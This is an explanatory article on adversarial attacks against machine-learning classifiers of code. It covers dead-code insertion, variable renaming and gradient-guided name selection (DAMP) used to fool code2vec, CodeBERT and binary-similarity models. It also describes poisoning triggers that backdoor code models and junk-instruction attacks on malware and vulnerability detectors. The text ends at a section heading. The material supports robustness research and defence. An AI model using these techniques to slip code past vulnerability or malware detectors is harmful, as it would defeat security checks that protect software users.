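# Dead-code insertion as an attack on program classifiers, and how models learn to recognise inserted templates

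## Program classifiers, adversarial examples and dead code

A program classifier is a machine-learning model that predicts a property of a piece of code, such as what it does, whether it contains a vulnerability or who wrote it. A classifier that is accurate on ordinary code can still change its prediction after an edit that doesn't affect how the program runs. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) demonstrates this with code2vec, a classifier that predicts a method's name from its body. Given a Java method that sorts an array of integers, code2vec predicts the name "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. When the line `int upperhexdigits;`, which declares an unused variable, is added at the end, the method still sorts the array, but code2vec predicts "escape" with a probability of 100%.

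The added line is dead code, meaning code that does not change what the program does, either because it never runs or because nothing uses its result. An unused declaration like this one is about the smallest possible piece of dead code. Attackers also insert whole unreachable blocks, each placed behind a guard, which is a condition that is never true.

### What a classifier reads and what it predicts

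A neural network computes on numbers, so its designers must choose how to represent code. The simplest representation is a sequence of tokens (keywords, names and symbols) in the order they appear in the file. CodeBERT takes this sequence as input. In *CodeBERT* (2020), Feng, Guo and colleagues trained a Transformer (the neural architecture behind most large language models) with 125 million parameters on code in six programming languages, largely by having it fill in hidden tokens. They then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. The related models CodeGPT, CodeT5 and GraphCodeBERT are trained in the same two steps, but with other architectures or extra inputs.

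Other models first parse the code into a syntax tree. The leaves of the tree are the names and values in the program, the inner nodes are constructs such as loops and assignments, and the model describes the program by the paths between leaves. A path alone records structure but not wording, so `flag = true` and `a = b` share the same path, an example given in *On the Impact of Multiple Source Code Representations on Software Engineering Tasks* (2021). *code2vec* (Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2018) presents a model of the same name, trained on some 14 million methods. The model represents a method as an unordered bag of these paths, each with the two words at its ends. It combines them into a single vector, using learned weights for the paths, and predicts the method's name from that vector.

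Graphs are the third common input. *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) supplements the token sequence with a data-flow graph. Its nodes are the program's variables, and an edge runs from one variable to another if the second gets its value from the first. For the statement `v = max_value - min_value`, edges run from `max_value` and `min_value` to `v`, so the model has some evidence of what `v` is even though its name is uninformative.

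The labels vary more than the inputs do. code2vec predicts a method name from about 200,000 possibilities. A defect classifier may have only two labels, vulnerable and benign, or it may pick which of two to five variables belongs in a blank slot. Clone detectors predict whether two pieces of code do the same job. Authorship classifiers predict who wrote a program, and *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) cites two earlier attacks on such models. Malware classifiers usually work from the compiled program. *Generation & Evaluation of Adversarial Examples for Malware Obfuscation* (Park, Khan and Yener, 2019) attacks networks that read a Windows executable as a grey-scale picture, one pixel per byte, and sort it into one of 25 malware classes in one dataset and one of nine in another.

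### Same behaviour, different prediction

Researchers call the altered sorting method an adversarial example. The victim classifier, M, is the model whose prediction the attacker wants to change. If M labels a program P correctly, with M(P) = y, then an adversarial example is a program P′ that behaves exactly as P does but for which M(P′) ≠ y.

It is often hard to check that an altered program still behaves like the original. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, point out that most benchmarks consist of isolated snippets that cannot be run. They therefore do not claim formal equivalence for their altered programs, and they test behaviour by execution on only one dataset. Dead code is appealing partly because it avoids this difficulty. Yefet and colleagues restrict themselves to renaming variables and adding dead code because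 an attacker can do either safely without analysing what the program means, whereas swapping two statements requires knowing that neither depends on the other.

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image classification, and there the attacker has an easier time. A picture is a grid of brightness values. An attacker can nudge every value by a tiny amount in whichever direction raises the classifier's error, and the result looks the same to a person. Code offers nothing to nudge. A variable name is one entry in a list of possible names, and there is no name that lies one per cent of the way from `array` to `ttypes`. The mathematics fails at the same point: the network looks a name up by its position in the list, and the derivative of the error with respect to that position is zero almost everywhere, so it does not tell the attacker which way to go. (Attackers have a way around this,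 which involves treating the name as a probability distribution over the whole list.)

Park and colleagues show that applying image noise to a program can change what the program does. Read as machine code, two neighbouring pixels with the values 137 and 200 are the instruction `mov eax, ecx`, which copies the contents of the processor register `ecx` into the register `eax`. Raising the second pixel to 201, a change too small to see, turns the instruction into `mov ecx, ecx`, which copies `ecx` onto itself, so the program no longer copies anything into `eax` at that step.

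Anyone who reads a program can see every edit to it, so a "small" change must mean something different for code. Yefet and colleagues measure size by the number of edits and allow only one, which either renames a variable or adds an unused declaration.

### Why idle code moves the prediction

An unused variable can outweigh an entire sorting loop in code2vec's prediction because the model neither runs the code nor checks whether anything reads the variable. It has learned which words and which syntax-tree paths tend to occur in methods with which names. Each path, together with its two end words, becomes a vector cᵢ. The model scores each cᵢ against a learned vector a and turns the scores into weights, αᵢ = exp(cᵢ · a) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ · a). The code vector is the weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ. An inserted declaration adds leaves to the syntax tree and hence new paths to the bag. Since the weights sum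 to one, any weight on the new paths reduces the total weight on the old ones. If the new paths score high enough, the code vector moves away from the region of "sort" and towards another label.

The other label is plausible in this case. Routines called "escape" commonly rewrite special characters as hexadecimal codes, so one would expect to find a table of upper-case hex digits in them. Presumably the training data contained enough such methods for the name alone to be strong evidence.

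Alon and colleagues had measured how much their model depends on the words in code. With its full input, it reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with 100 as the maximum) of 58.4. The score fell to 12.3 when they hid the words at the ends of the paths and left only the structure, but only to 40.6 when they hid the structure and kept the words. They list "Dependency on variable names" among the model's limitations and trace it to the training data, which came from popular open-source projects where programmers mostly choose good names. Relying on names is sensible for such code, but it becomes a weakness when somebody chooses names to mislead the model.

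Comparisons by Yefet and colleagues suggest that these links are statistical and owe little to the meaning of the words. They tried to push code2vec towards the label "mergeFrom" by adding an unused variable declaration. Naming the variable `mergeFrom`, or giving it one of the names closest to that in the model's own representation, worked on 0.18% of methods. Choosing names by the share of their appearances in the training data that fell in methods called "mergeFrom" worked on about 71%. Their own method, which uses the model's gradients to choose the name, worked on about 77%, so for this label simple counting was nearly as effective. But association cannot explain every success. When the aim was to produce any wrong label, names drawn at random from the vocabulary succeeded on 45% of methods, given the same number of tries. Many of the model's correct predictions seem to have been fragile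 to begin with.

Adding a data-flow graph to the input, as GraphCodeBERT (Guo et al.) does, could help a model recognise an unused variable, which appears in the graph as a node without edges. But GraphCodeBERT restricts attention only where the graph's nodes are involved, so the code tokens, including the unused name, can all still influence one another. Whether such a model learns to discount an isolated variable depends on its training, and ordinary training doesn't require it to.

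Long before any of these models existed, virus writers inserted "no operation" instructions, or pairs of instructions that cancel out, to make each copy of a virus look different from the last. Christodorescu and Jha (2003), in *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, tested three commercial virus scanners against disguises of this general kind and found that "very simple obfuscation transformations" could subvert all three. Park and colleagues apply the same technique to neural networks. From a list of 23 do-nothing instruction sequences, their algorithm chooses and places those that make the program's picture resemble an image-style adversarial example as closely as possible, while leaving the original instructions intact. They report misclassification rates of up to 100%. The main difference from the attacks on virus scanners is that the choice of padding matters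 more. Any padding that interrupts a known pattern can prevent a match, but a classifier also uses the padding as input to its prediction, so an attacker benefits from selecting it.

### Kinds of attack

The "escape" example is a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks a wrong label in advance and succeeds only if the classifier predicts it. A non-targeted attack is easier because any wrong label will do. Yefet and colleagues drew ten target labels at random. The gradient-chosen declaration reached the target on 77% of methods for "mergeFrom", but on less than 23% for each of the other nine labels, and on less than 2% for "value". A flip to a chosen label at 100% confidence is therefore far from typical. When a classifier has only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong label.

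Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker can only submit programs and see the output. Park and colleagues give their black-box attacker only the predicted label. The attacker in Duan and colleagues' experiments also gets the model's confidence scores, and can therefore tell whether an edit that failed to change the label brought the model closer to changing it. Yefet and colleagues note that an attacker without access to a model could train an imitation from its answers and compute gradients on that, although they found no significant evidence in their own experiments that adversarial examples transferred from one model to another.

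All of these attacks happen at prediction time, against a model already trained in good faith. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, call them evasion attacks and distinguish them from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training. A poisoner plants training examples that pair a chosen pattern, the trigger, with a label of the attacker's choice. The model learns the link, so the attacker can later get that label by inserting the trigger. Dead code is a common trigger, often an `if` or `while` whose condition is always false. Yang and colleagues hold that a realistic attacker could contaminate no more than about 5% of the training data. The inserted text may look much the same in both kinds of attack, but a poisoner creates the association it exploits, while an evasion attacker has to find one that the model learned from ordinary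 code.

### Attack success rate and robustness

Two measures recur in this literature: the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs whose prediction changes as the attacker wants, and robustness, which is the share on which the attack fails. Yefet and colleagues found that against a non-targeted attack that inserted one unused declaration, code2vec was 21.83% robust (another table in their paper gives 22.83%), which is an attack success rate of 78.17%. It was only 6% robust when the attack renamed an existing variable instead. They suspect renaming is more effective because an existing name usually occurs in several places, so one renaming changes more of the model's input.

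Researchers usually attack only the inputs that a model already classifies correctly, because a wrong prediction cannot be spoiled. The success rate therefore does not show how accurate the model was before the attack. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT to detect vulnerabilities in a suite of C programs, and it classified 63.76% of 2,732 test functions correctly. They attacked those 1,742 functions with a method that combines dead code with rewritten control structures, reordered statements and renamed variables, and it flipped 98.88% of the predictions. Accuracy fell from 63.76% to under 1%, but the model had only two labels to choose from and was already wrong on more than a third of the functions, so it was poor at the task before the attack.

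Success rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable. A method-name predictor with 200,000 labels can be wrong in far more ways than a vulnerability detector with two. The number of tries also matters, because an attacker allowed to test hundreds of candidate insertions against the model will find a working one more often than an attacker limited to four.

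## Forms of inserted dead code and the limits of removing it

The Java method below returns the largest number in an array. It contains four insertions, each with a comment beside it, although an attacker would normally use only one.

```java
int largest(int[] values) {
    int best = values[0];
    int upperhexdigits;                         // unused declaration
    if (false) { int introsorter = 0; }         // literally false guard
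    if (Math.sin(best) < -2) {                  // guard false by arithmetic
        System.out.println("fail");
    }
    String best_2 = "while (low <= high) {";    // line from another program
    for (int v : values) {
        if (v > best) best = v;
    }
    return best;
}
```

The method returns the same number with or without these lines. For that to be true, each line has to meet conditions that are easy to get wrong.

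### What each insertion requires

Yefet and colleagues attacked code2vec with the unused declaration. Its constant part is `int` and the semicolon, and its only slot is the name. The name must be a legal identifier that doesn't clash with another variable, and they checked this before accepting one. They put the declaration at the end of the method, which works for a sorting method that returns nothing. But `largest` ends with a `return`, and Java code with a statement after it won't compile, so the declaration has to go before the `return`.

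The literally false guard comes from *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020). The template is `if (false) { int <HOLE> = 0; }`, where the hole is a slot for a variable name. Java checks the block even though it never runs, so the types must be right and every name must be declared. Java accepts `if (false)`, which programmers use to switch off debugging code, but rejects a `while (false)` loop because its body is unreachable.

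Python checks much less in advance, but a block that never runs can still change what a function does. An assignment anywhere in a Python function makes the name local to that function. If a function reads a global variable `limit` and an attacker adds `if False: limit = 0`, the function crashes when it tries to read `limit`, because Python now treats it as a local variable, which has no value. A check for name clashes therefore has to cover the names a function reads as well as those it declares.

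The sine of a number is never below −1, so `Math.sin(best) < -2` is false for every array. The example is adapted from *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020), which uses blocks of this kind as poisoning triggers. The function, the threshold and the message can all be slots. The guard runs every time even though the block never does, so `best` must already have a value and the check must not raise an error or alter anything. The paper's own fixed template, `if random() < 0: print("fail")`, doesn't quite meet this standard, because every call to Python's `random()` advances the random-number generator. A simulation that starts from a fixed seed could therefore produce different results after the insertion.

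*DIP* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2023) inserts dead code as a string variable. The attacker copies a line from another program, puts it in quotation marks and assigns it to a new variable, named after the victim program's most frequent variable with `_2` added. The template is fixed except for two slots, the name and the quoted text. Java does not parse text inside quotation marks, so the copied line can mention variables and functions that don't exist in the victim program. Na and colleagues say that their method always guarantees compilable code, but this is slightly too strong. Quotation marks and backslashes in the copied line need escaping, a variable called `best_2` may already exist, and Java does not allow a string declaration, or any other statement, after a `return`.

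### Why a print statement is not dead code

Some papers treat an added print statement as equally harmless. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues include one among their eight "semantics-preserving" transformations. In their opening example, adding logging statements to a Java method changes the prediction of code2seq, a relative of code2vec, from "indexOfTarget" to "search". Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 papers that test code models with altered programs in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*. They define dead-code insertion as adding code that never executes, but the forms they list include print statements whose output is "irrelevant to the program logic".

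A print statement that runs changes the program's output. This may not matter to a person watching a terminal, but it matters to a program that reads the output or a contest judge that compares it with the expected answer. If the same statement is placed behind a condition that is always false, it never runs and is therefore dead code.

The distinction also affects the measured results. When gradients were used to fill the slot, the print statement lowered code2seq's F1 score by 10.2 points and the `if (false)` block lowered it by only 2.9, so averaging the two would overstate the effect of dead code alone on code2seq. For a simpler model that reads the code as a sequence, the `if (false)` block had the larger effect, at 7.7 points against 6.1 for the print statement.

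### From fixed to learned insertions

Any of the four insertions becomes a fixed template if the attacker pastes the same text into every program. Yefet and colleagues found a few declarations that work across programs. Adding `int introsorter = 0;` to several unrelated methods changed code2vec's prediction to "sort" each time, with a probability of 100%. But most of their insertions worked only on the program for which they had chosen the name.

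An insertion that leaves the name open is parameterised, as with the unused declaration and the `if (false)` block. A guard that is false by arithmetic can vary more. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi draw whole blocks at random from a grammar, which is a set of rules for assembling code. Each block is an `if` or `while` statement that compares the value of one of five functions (sine, cosine, exponential, square root or random) with a number between −100 and 100. The comparison operator also varies, and the number is chosen to make the comparison false. The body prints a message or raises an exception. Two draws are rarely identical, but they all share this structure.

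The copied string is a learned insertion, because a pre-trained model selects it from real code, but the unused string variable that holds it is still a parameterised template. Other attacks in Asgari and colleagues' catalogue rely less on a template. Some copy code from an unrelated program into a dead branch, so little besides the guard stays the same from one program to the next. Others build the dead block from common patterns mined from existing code.

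A defender has to recognise insertions by what they have in common, so fixed templates are generally the easiest to find and learned insertions the hardest. But a constant part helps the defender only if it is unusual. `int` followed by a name and a semicolon appears throughout ordinary Java, whereas hardly anyone writes a block that declares a zero behind `if (false)`. An unused string that contains a line of code is also unusual, even if the line itself looks natural.

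### Position and length

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues randomly insert their block at either the beginning or the end of a function. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi put their fixed template at the start, and DIP tries positions between statements throughout the program. In preliminary experiments, Yefet and colleagues found that their declaration worked about as well anywhere as at the end. One would expect this of code2vec, since it represents code as an unordered bag of paths.

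Position should matter more to a model that takes only a limited number of tokens. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi cut programs to 128 tokens when training one of their models. An insertion at the end of a long function may then be cut off, while one at the start pushes some of the original code past the limit. The `if (false)` block has only 11 tokens, so it displaces little code, but longer insertions displace more.

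In *Fool Me If You Can*, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the inserted code while keeping its position fixed. They studied six models that judge whether two compiled functions do the same job, which helps analysts find a known bug in a program whose source code they don't have. They used a compiler option to reserve space at the entry of each function, then filled it with randomly sampled instructions, preceded by a jump that always skips them. This junk code took up 20 to 100 bytes, or about 6 to 16 instructions on average, and the experiment produced 3,020 altered binaries.

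The junk code reduced performance overall, but the models differed widely. SAFE and BinShot, which rely on features of individual instructions, did worst on recall, the share of matching pairs that a model recognises as matching. Asm2Vec, which samples random walks along possible execution paths, was the least affected. Uhm and colleagues suggest that these walks bypass the junk.

Their separate test with instructions that do run supports this explanation. They inserted sequences that cancel themselves out, for instance by subtracting a number from a register and later adding it back. This time Asm2Vec's recall fell sharply, because a walk along the execution path includes these instructions. Genius and Gemini, which read a graph of the function's blocks and the jumps between them, showed the opposite pattern. The self-cancelling instructions made the first block longer but didn't change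 the shape of the graph, and both models still performed well. The skipped junk added a block and a jump to the graph, and both models got worse. When the researchers used an obfuscation tool to insert unreachable blocks during compilation, Genius's recall fell from 0.952 to 0.589.

Random junk mainly makes matching functions look different. To make different functions look alike, Uhm and colleagues had to choose the instructions. Their algorithm samples candidates from the function it wants to imitate, scores each one with the model, keeps the best and repeats until the similarity score passes a threshold or space runs out. With at most 20 inserted instructions, it succeeded against BinShot in 61% to 98% of cases, depending on which of ten functions it imitated. With at most 100, it succeeded in at least 98.9%. The successful insertions averaged fewer than 15 instructions. Some of the altered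 functions also caused errors in other models. Trex's accuracy fell to 68% for one imitated function, but Genius's never fell below 94%.

Uhm and colleagues always inserted the dead code at the function entry, partly to isolate the effect of length and partly because language models tend to give more weight to the beginning of their input. The same code might do less damage further down, but these experiments did not test that.

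### Deleting dead code before classification

The obvious defence against inserted code that does nothing is to delete it before the program is classified. Giving the model more information about the program's structure is a weak substitute. *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation* (2022) reports that Transformers given the syntax tree did only marginally better on altered code than those given the plain sequence.

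Unused variables are the easy case because compilers can find them with liveness analysis, which works backwards through a program and records which variables a later statement may still read. *Mechanized semantics* (2010) gives the example `x := 1; y := y + 1; x := 2`. The compiler can delete `x := 1` because the program overwrites `x` before anything reads it. It can use the same analysis to remove `upperhexdigits` and `best_2` from the method above.

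Yefet and colleagues concede that removing unused variables would seem to stop their attack, but reply that detecting unreachable code is undecidable in general. This is true, but their attack inserts an unused declaration rather than an unreachable block, and an ordinary check would find it. Their point does apply to a slightly more careful attacker, who gives the variable a value and adds a statement that prints it behind the sine guard. Unless the compiler can show that the guard is false, it must assume that the print statement might run and keep the variable.

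Some guards are much harder to recognise as false than others. A compiler evaluates constant conditions such as `false` or `1 == 0` and removes the blocks behind them. But Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi report that clang/LLVM, a widely used C compiler, does not recognise `sin(x) < -2` as false even at its highest optimisation level. JBMC, a tool that translates Java programs into logical formulas and passes them to an automated solver, could not prove it false either. Compiler developers could add a rule that a sine lies between −1 and 1, but the attacker would then pick another mathematical fact. The defender would have to work out each new fact from the guard alone, which is harder than writing a guard that contradicts a known fact.

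No collection of such rules can be complete. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a given statement is reachable. For any program Q with a fixed input, we could write a new program that runs Q and then prints "done". The print statement is reachable exactly when Q finishes, so the tool would also decide whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Any real tool must therefore leave some dead code in place or occasionally delete code that matters, and compilers are designed to leave it. The proof only rules out a tool that works on every program, so the guards attackers actually write may still be easy to analyse.

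Compilers also miss dead code that nobody has tried to hide. *Finding Missed Code Size Optimizations in Compilers using LLMs* (2025) describes five bugs in which a compiler failed to identify and remove it. In one, GCC could reduce a loop to a constant until the researchers added two dead conditions. An older version of GCC had handled the same code correctly. Such failures are common enough that Theodoridis and colleagues use dead-code elimination to look for missed optimisations in GCC and LLVM, as summarised in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026). A defence built on a compiler pass may therefore behave differently when the compiler changes.

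### Is imperfect removal good enough?

A defender may not need a complete tool, because most published insertions are simple. Asgari and colleagues found dead-code insertion in 64.5% of the papers they reviewed, and their examples are largely `if (false)` blocks, conditions like `1 == 0`, unused variables, needless imports and empty loops. An unused-variable check and a pass that evaluates constant conditions would delete many of these. A high attack success rate with such a template therefore shows that the classifier on its own is fragile, but not that the attack would survive basic cleaning.

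Removing dead code works less well against an attacker who expects it. The attacker can replace `false` with `Math.sin(best) < -2` and leave the rest of the block unchanged. They may then have to search for a new name to fill the slot, because the new condition adds words to the model's input, but this takes little extra work.

Removing dead code also creates problems for the defender. A compiler pass needs code that compiles, and much of the code given to classifiers does not. Duan and colleagues noted that most examples in the usual benchmarks are isolated snippets whose types and functions are defined elsewhere. A defender can parse a snippet and delete variables that nothing reads, but without the missing definitions this isn't always safe. In C++, a program can lock a shared resource by declaring an object that it never mentions again. Creating the object takes the lock, so deleting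 the apparently unused declaration removes the protection. A classifier that looks for concurrency bugs would then report a bug that the cleaning had introduced.

Even when the code compiles, a standard compiler pass returns an intermediate or machine-level program, which is of little use to a classifier trained on source code. The defender must either write a cleaner that works on source code or train a new classifier on the compiler's output. Cleaning the training data too would be sensible, because honest programmers also leave behind unused variables and disabled debugging blocks, and a classifier trained with these left in would then be used on code that lacks them.

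Some of the dead code that programmers write themselves is evidence the classifier needs. For example, a C programmer may try to reject negative lengths with `if (len < 0)`, forgetting that `len` is unsigned and so can never be negative. An optimising compiler will delete this check as dead code, and a vulnerability detector run only on the cleaned program will then lack a sign of the programmer's mistake.

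## Choosing the inserted name with the model's gradients

An unused declaration has only one slot, the variable's name, and almost any name leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The hard part is finding a name that changes the prediction. Yefet and colleagues' published code limits the search to 100,000 of the about 1.3 million words that code2vec's vocabulary can hold, but testing each one would still take 100,000 runs of the model for every program. Their method, DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of all these names at once, then tests only the few with the best estimates.

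### One step of the attack

DAMP starts from a declaration with a random name. It then calculates how the model's error would change if the name changed, using the same calculus that trains a network. A loss function J(θ, c, y) measures how far a model with weights θ is from predicting the label y for the code c. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss while the code and its label stay fixed, whereas DAMP keeps the weights fixed and changes the name.

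DAMP represents the name as a one-hot vector because the derivative with respect to the name's position in the vocabulary is zero. The vector has one entry for every name, with a 1 for the current name and 0 for all the others. Multiplying the model's table of word vectors by this vector gives the same word vector as an ordinary lookup, but with a useful derivative.

For a targeted attack with target label t, the update is

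v′ = v − η ∇ᵥJ(θ, c, t)

where v is the one-hot vector of the current name and η is the step size. The gradient ∇ᵥJ lists how steeply the loss rises with each entry of v, so subtracting it lowers the loss for t and brings the model closer to predicting t. A non-targeted attack has no t to aim for. DAMP instead moves away from the correct label y, by adding the gradient of the ordinary loss:

v′ = v + η ∇ᵥJ(θ, c, y)

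In both cases v′ is no longer one-hot, so it doesn't correspond to any name. DAMP takes the name whose entry in v′ is largest, writes it into the declaration and runs the model on the modified program.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only `tmp`, `upperhexdigits` and `count`, and the attacker starts with `int tmp;`, whose one-hot vector is (1, 0, 0). Suppose also that the gradient of the loss for the target label "escape" is (0.2, −1.5, 0.4). With a step size of 1, the new vector is

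(1, 0, 0) − (0.2, −1.5, 0.4) = (0.8, 1.5, −0.4)

The second entry is the largest, so the declaration becomes `int upperhexdigits;`. If the model now predicts "escape", the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, DAMP computes a new gradient with `upperhexdigits` in the slot and takes another step.

One gradient can score the whole vocabulary because, by the chain rule, the entry for each name is the dot product of that name's word vector with the gradient of the loss at the slot. The difference between two entries estimates how much the loss would change if one name replaced the other, which in the example is −1.5 − 0.2 = −1.7. Since the entries are dot products, names with long vectors can have large entries. This fits a finding in *STRATA* (2020) that the length of a name's vector in code2seq correlates closely with the name's effect when an attacker swaps it in for a variable.

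The estimate can be wrong because it extends the loss's slope at the current name in a straight line, but replacing a name is a jump, and the loss may curve in between. DAMP therefore has to test each candidate on the real model.

The step also has to be large enough to change the name, whereas an attacker working on images wants steps too small to see. With a step size of 0.1, the vector in the example would be (0.98, 0.15, −0.04), and the largest entry would still belong to `tmp`. The current name's entry starts 1 ahead of the others, and a step that doesn't overcome that lead leaves the name unchanged. Once the step is large enough, its exact size doesn't matter, because it doesn't affect how the other names rank against each other.

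Yefet and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector, which lets them compare actual names directly. They rejected a more obvious design, which moves the word vector itself and then searches for a real name near the new position. The nearest name may not be the best one, because it could still lie in a direction that barely lowers the loss.

### Searching by width and depth

One step sometimes isn't enough, and the largest gradient entry doesn't always give the right name. DAMP therefore runs a breadth-first search. Its width is the number of top-ranked names it tries after each gradient, and its depth is the maximum number of steps. Against code2vec, both were set to 2, so DAMP tries the top two names and, if neither works, computes a new gradient at each and tries two more from each. It tests at most six names per program, and the search takes a few seconds at most.

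If none of these names works, the attack fails, but a wider or deeper search might still find one that does, because the loss isn't convex. A robustness figure for DAMP is therefore an upper limit on how robust the model is to unused declarations in general.

### How often a gradient-chosen name works

Yefet and colleagues tested DAMP on Java methods from 300 projects that were not in the training data. In non-targeted attacks that inserted an unused declaration, code2vec's robustness was 21.83% when DAMP chose the variable's name, 54.90% when the name was random, and 84.00% when it came from a frequency baseline. All three attacks had the same number of tries.

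Oddly, the baseline, which picks the name with the largest share of its appearances under a given label, did worse than choosing at random. One possible reason is that the score favours rare names. A name that appears only once in the training data, in a method with the right label, gets a perfect score of 1, although the model can't have learned much about it from a single example. The baseline also needs a target label, so it is poorly suited to an untargeted attack.

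Renaming an existing variable was even more effective (6.00% robustness), which Yefet and colleagues attribute to the number of places where an existing name occurs. Random names also worked better as replacements (34.10% robustness) than in a new declaration (54.90%), so the gap does not depend on gradients. But renaming `array` to `ttypes` also removes the word "array" from a sorting method, while an insertion leaves all the original words in place. The experiments don't separate the effect of removing the original word from the effect of repeating the misleading one. Testing an unused variable that appears in several dead statements would help, because it would repeat the misleading word without removing anything.

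The results of the targeted attacks vary widely with the target label. The table gives code2vec's robustness in per cent for all ten target labels, each with at least 10,000 training examples. Lower robustness means a more effective attack.

| Target label | New declaration, name from DAMP | New declaration, name from frequency baseline | Existing variable renamed by DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| mergeFrom | 22.65 | 29.34 | 10.39 |
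| run | 77.63 | 62.87 | 51.52 |
| remove | 80.02 | 99.24 | 63.15 |
| load | 86.65 | 97.22 | 55.65 |
| init | 87.62 | 96.67 | 48.44 |
| isEmpty | 87.63 | 99.72 | 79.04 |
| add | 93.75 | 95.29 | 68.60 |
| size | 95.96 | 98.98 | 78.27 |
| clear | 97.89 | 98.55 | 82.80 |
| value | 98.33 | 98.16 | 76.75 |

The label "mergeFrom" is a clear outlier. Google's widely used Protocol Buffers compiler generates Java methods with this name, so the training data probably contained many near-identical examples with distinctive variable names. Labels such as "value" and "size" cover a much greater variety of methods, and presumably few words are as strongly associated with them. Even so, renaming a variable made the model predict "value" in 23.25% of methods.

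DAMP was more effective than the frequency baseline for eight of the ten targets. For "value" the two were almost equal, but for "run" the baseline succeeded on about 37% of methods and DAMP on about 22%. DAMP's short search evidently missed names that lead to "run". Naming the variable after the target label, or something close to it, worked on at most about 3% of methods for any target.

### A declaration that worked on several programs

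The declaration `int introsorter = 0;` is one of the few that worked on more than one program. Introsort is a common sorting algorithm, so the name's link with sorting is easy to understand. code2vec originally labelled one method "reverseArray" with a probability of 77.34%, and another, which returns an object's position in a collection, "indexOf" with a probability of 86.99%. With the declaration added, it labelled both "sort" with a probability of 100%.

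Yefet and colleagues compare this declaration to an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes an image classifier predict a certain label whatever else is in the picture. An attacker who finds such a declaration can paste it into any number of programs without computing more gradients. But such declarations are rare, as one would expect, because DAMP computes the gradient for one program, with all of that program's other words and paths in the input. A name that is just enough to change the prediction for one method may not be enough for another.

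Attacks of this kind still have trouble transferring between models. *A Small Leak Sinks All* (2025) attributes this to their reliance on knowledge of a particular victim model, and proposes a method that works without access to the victim. The paper lists the position and type of the insertion among the factors that may determine whether an adversarial example transfers.

### Models that split names into pieces

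code2vec treats each name as a single entry in its vocabulary, which suits a one-hot vector. Yefet and colleagues also attacked GGNN and GNN-FiLM, two graph networks that choose which variable belongs in a blank slot in a C# program and that read names character by character. For these models DAMP computes the gradient for each character and can assemble any string. In one program it renamed a local variable from `destination` to `scsqbhj`. The model then filled a slot in a different method with the wrong field, and since both fields had the same type, the program with the bug would still compile.

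These attacks renamed variables rather than inserting dead code. In the non-targeted setting, GGNN was 57.99% robust and GNN-FiLM 83.55%, even though DAMP took up to ten steps against GNN-FiLM and only three against GGNN. Both were far more robust to renaming than code2vec, but they also have far fewer possible answers. Yefet and colleagues suspect that GNN-FiLM relies more on the program's structure and less on names.

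DAMP's idea extends to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which split a name into several subword pieces. An attacker can compute a gradient for each piece, much as DAMP does for characters. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) uses token-level gradients in this way to fit a reusable string. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) objects that DAMP doesn't apply to these models because they have no single entry for a name, but this is true only of DAMP's implementation.

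*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* raises two other objections that are harder to answer. Victim models usually run on somebody else's server, where an attacker can't compute gradients. The update rule also doesn't favour names that a programmer might have chosen. `upperhexdigits` looks like a real variable, but a code reviewer would notice `scsqbhj`. Yefet and colleagues built a filter on the related idea that adversarial names tend not to fit the names around them.

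### Choosing where to make the change

DAMP optimises the word in the slot but not the slot's location. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues allow more kinds of change than Yefet and colleagues and also use gradients to choose the words, but they pick the locations at random. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, optimise the locations too. They call each possible location a site. Site selection is choosing which sites to change, and site perturbation is choosing the word to put at each one.

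Their example is a short Python function:

```python
def foo():
    b = 0
    r = b + 5
```

The example program has five sites. Two are the variables `b` and `r`, which an attacker can rename. The other three are the gaps before, between and after the two statements, where an attacker can insert a new statement. The attack renames `b` to `world` and inserts `print("set")` at the end, which changes the model's prediction from "foo" to "delete". The method handles a dead-code block in the same way as this print statement, which isn't dead code.

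Srikant and colleagues write the program P as a list of n positions, each holding a one-hot vector over a vocabulary of words. Two sets of variables describe the attack. A binary variable zᵢ is 1 if the attacker changes position i and 0 otherwise. A one-hot vector uᵢ gives the word that would go there. The perturbed program is then

P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u, with z₁ + … + zₙ ≤ k

At each position, the formula keeps the original word if zᵢ = 0 and uses the new one if zᵢ = 1. The example has 12 positions, counting the gaps, and its z has a 1 at positions 3 and 9, where `b` occurs, and at position 12, the gap at the end. The budget k limits how much the attacker may change. Taken literally, the constraint counts renaming `b` as two changes, because `b` occurs twice, but Srikant and colleagues evidently count it as one site.

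The attacker wants the z and u that minimise an attack loss, which is low when the model's prediction is far from the correct name. Trying every combination is feasible only for tiny cases. Five sites, ten possible words and a budget of two give about a thousand combinations, but realistic functions have more sites and realistic vocabularies have thousands of words.

### Relaxing the problem and solving it

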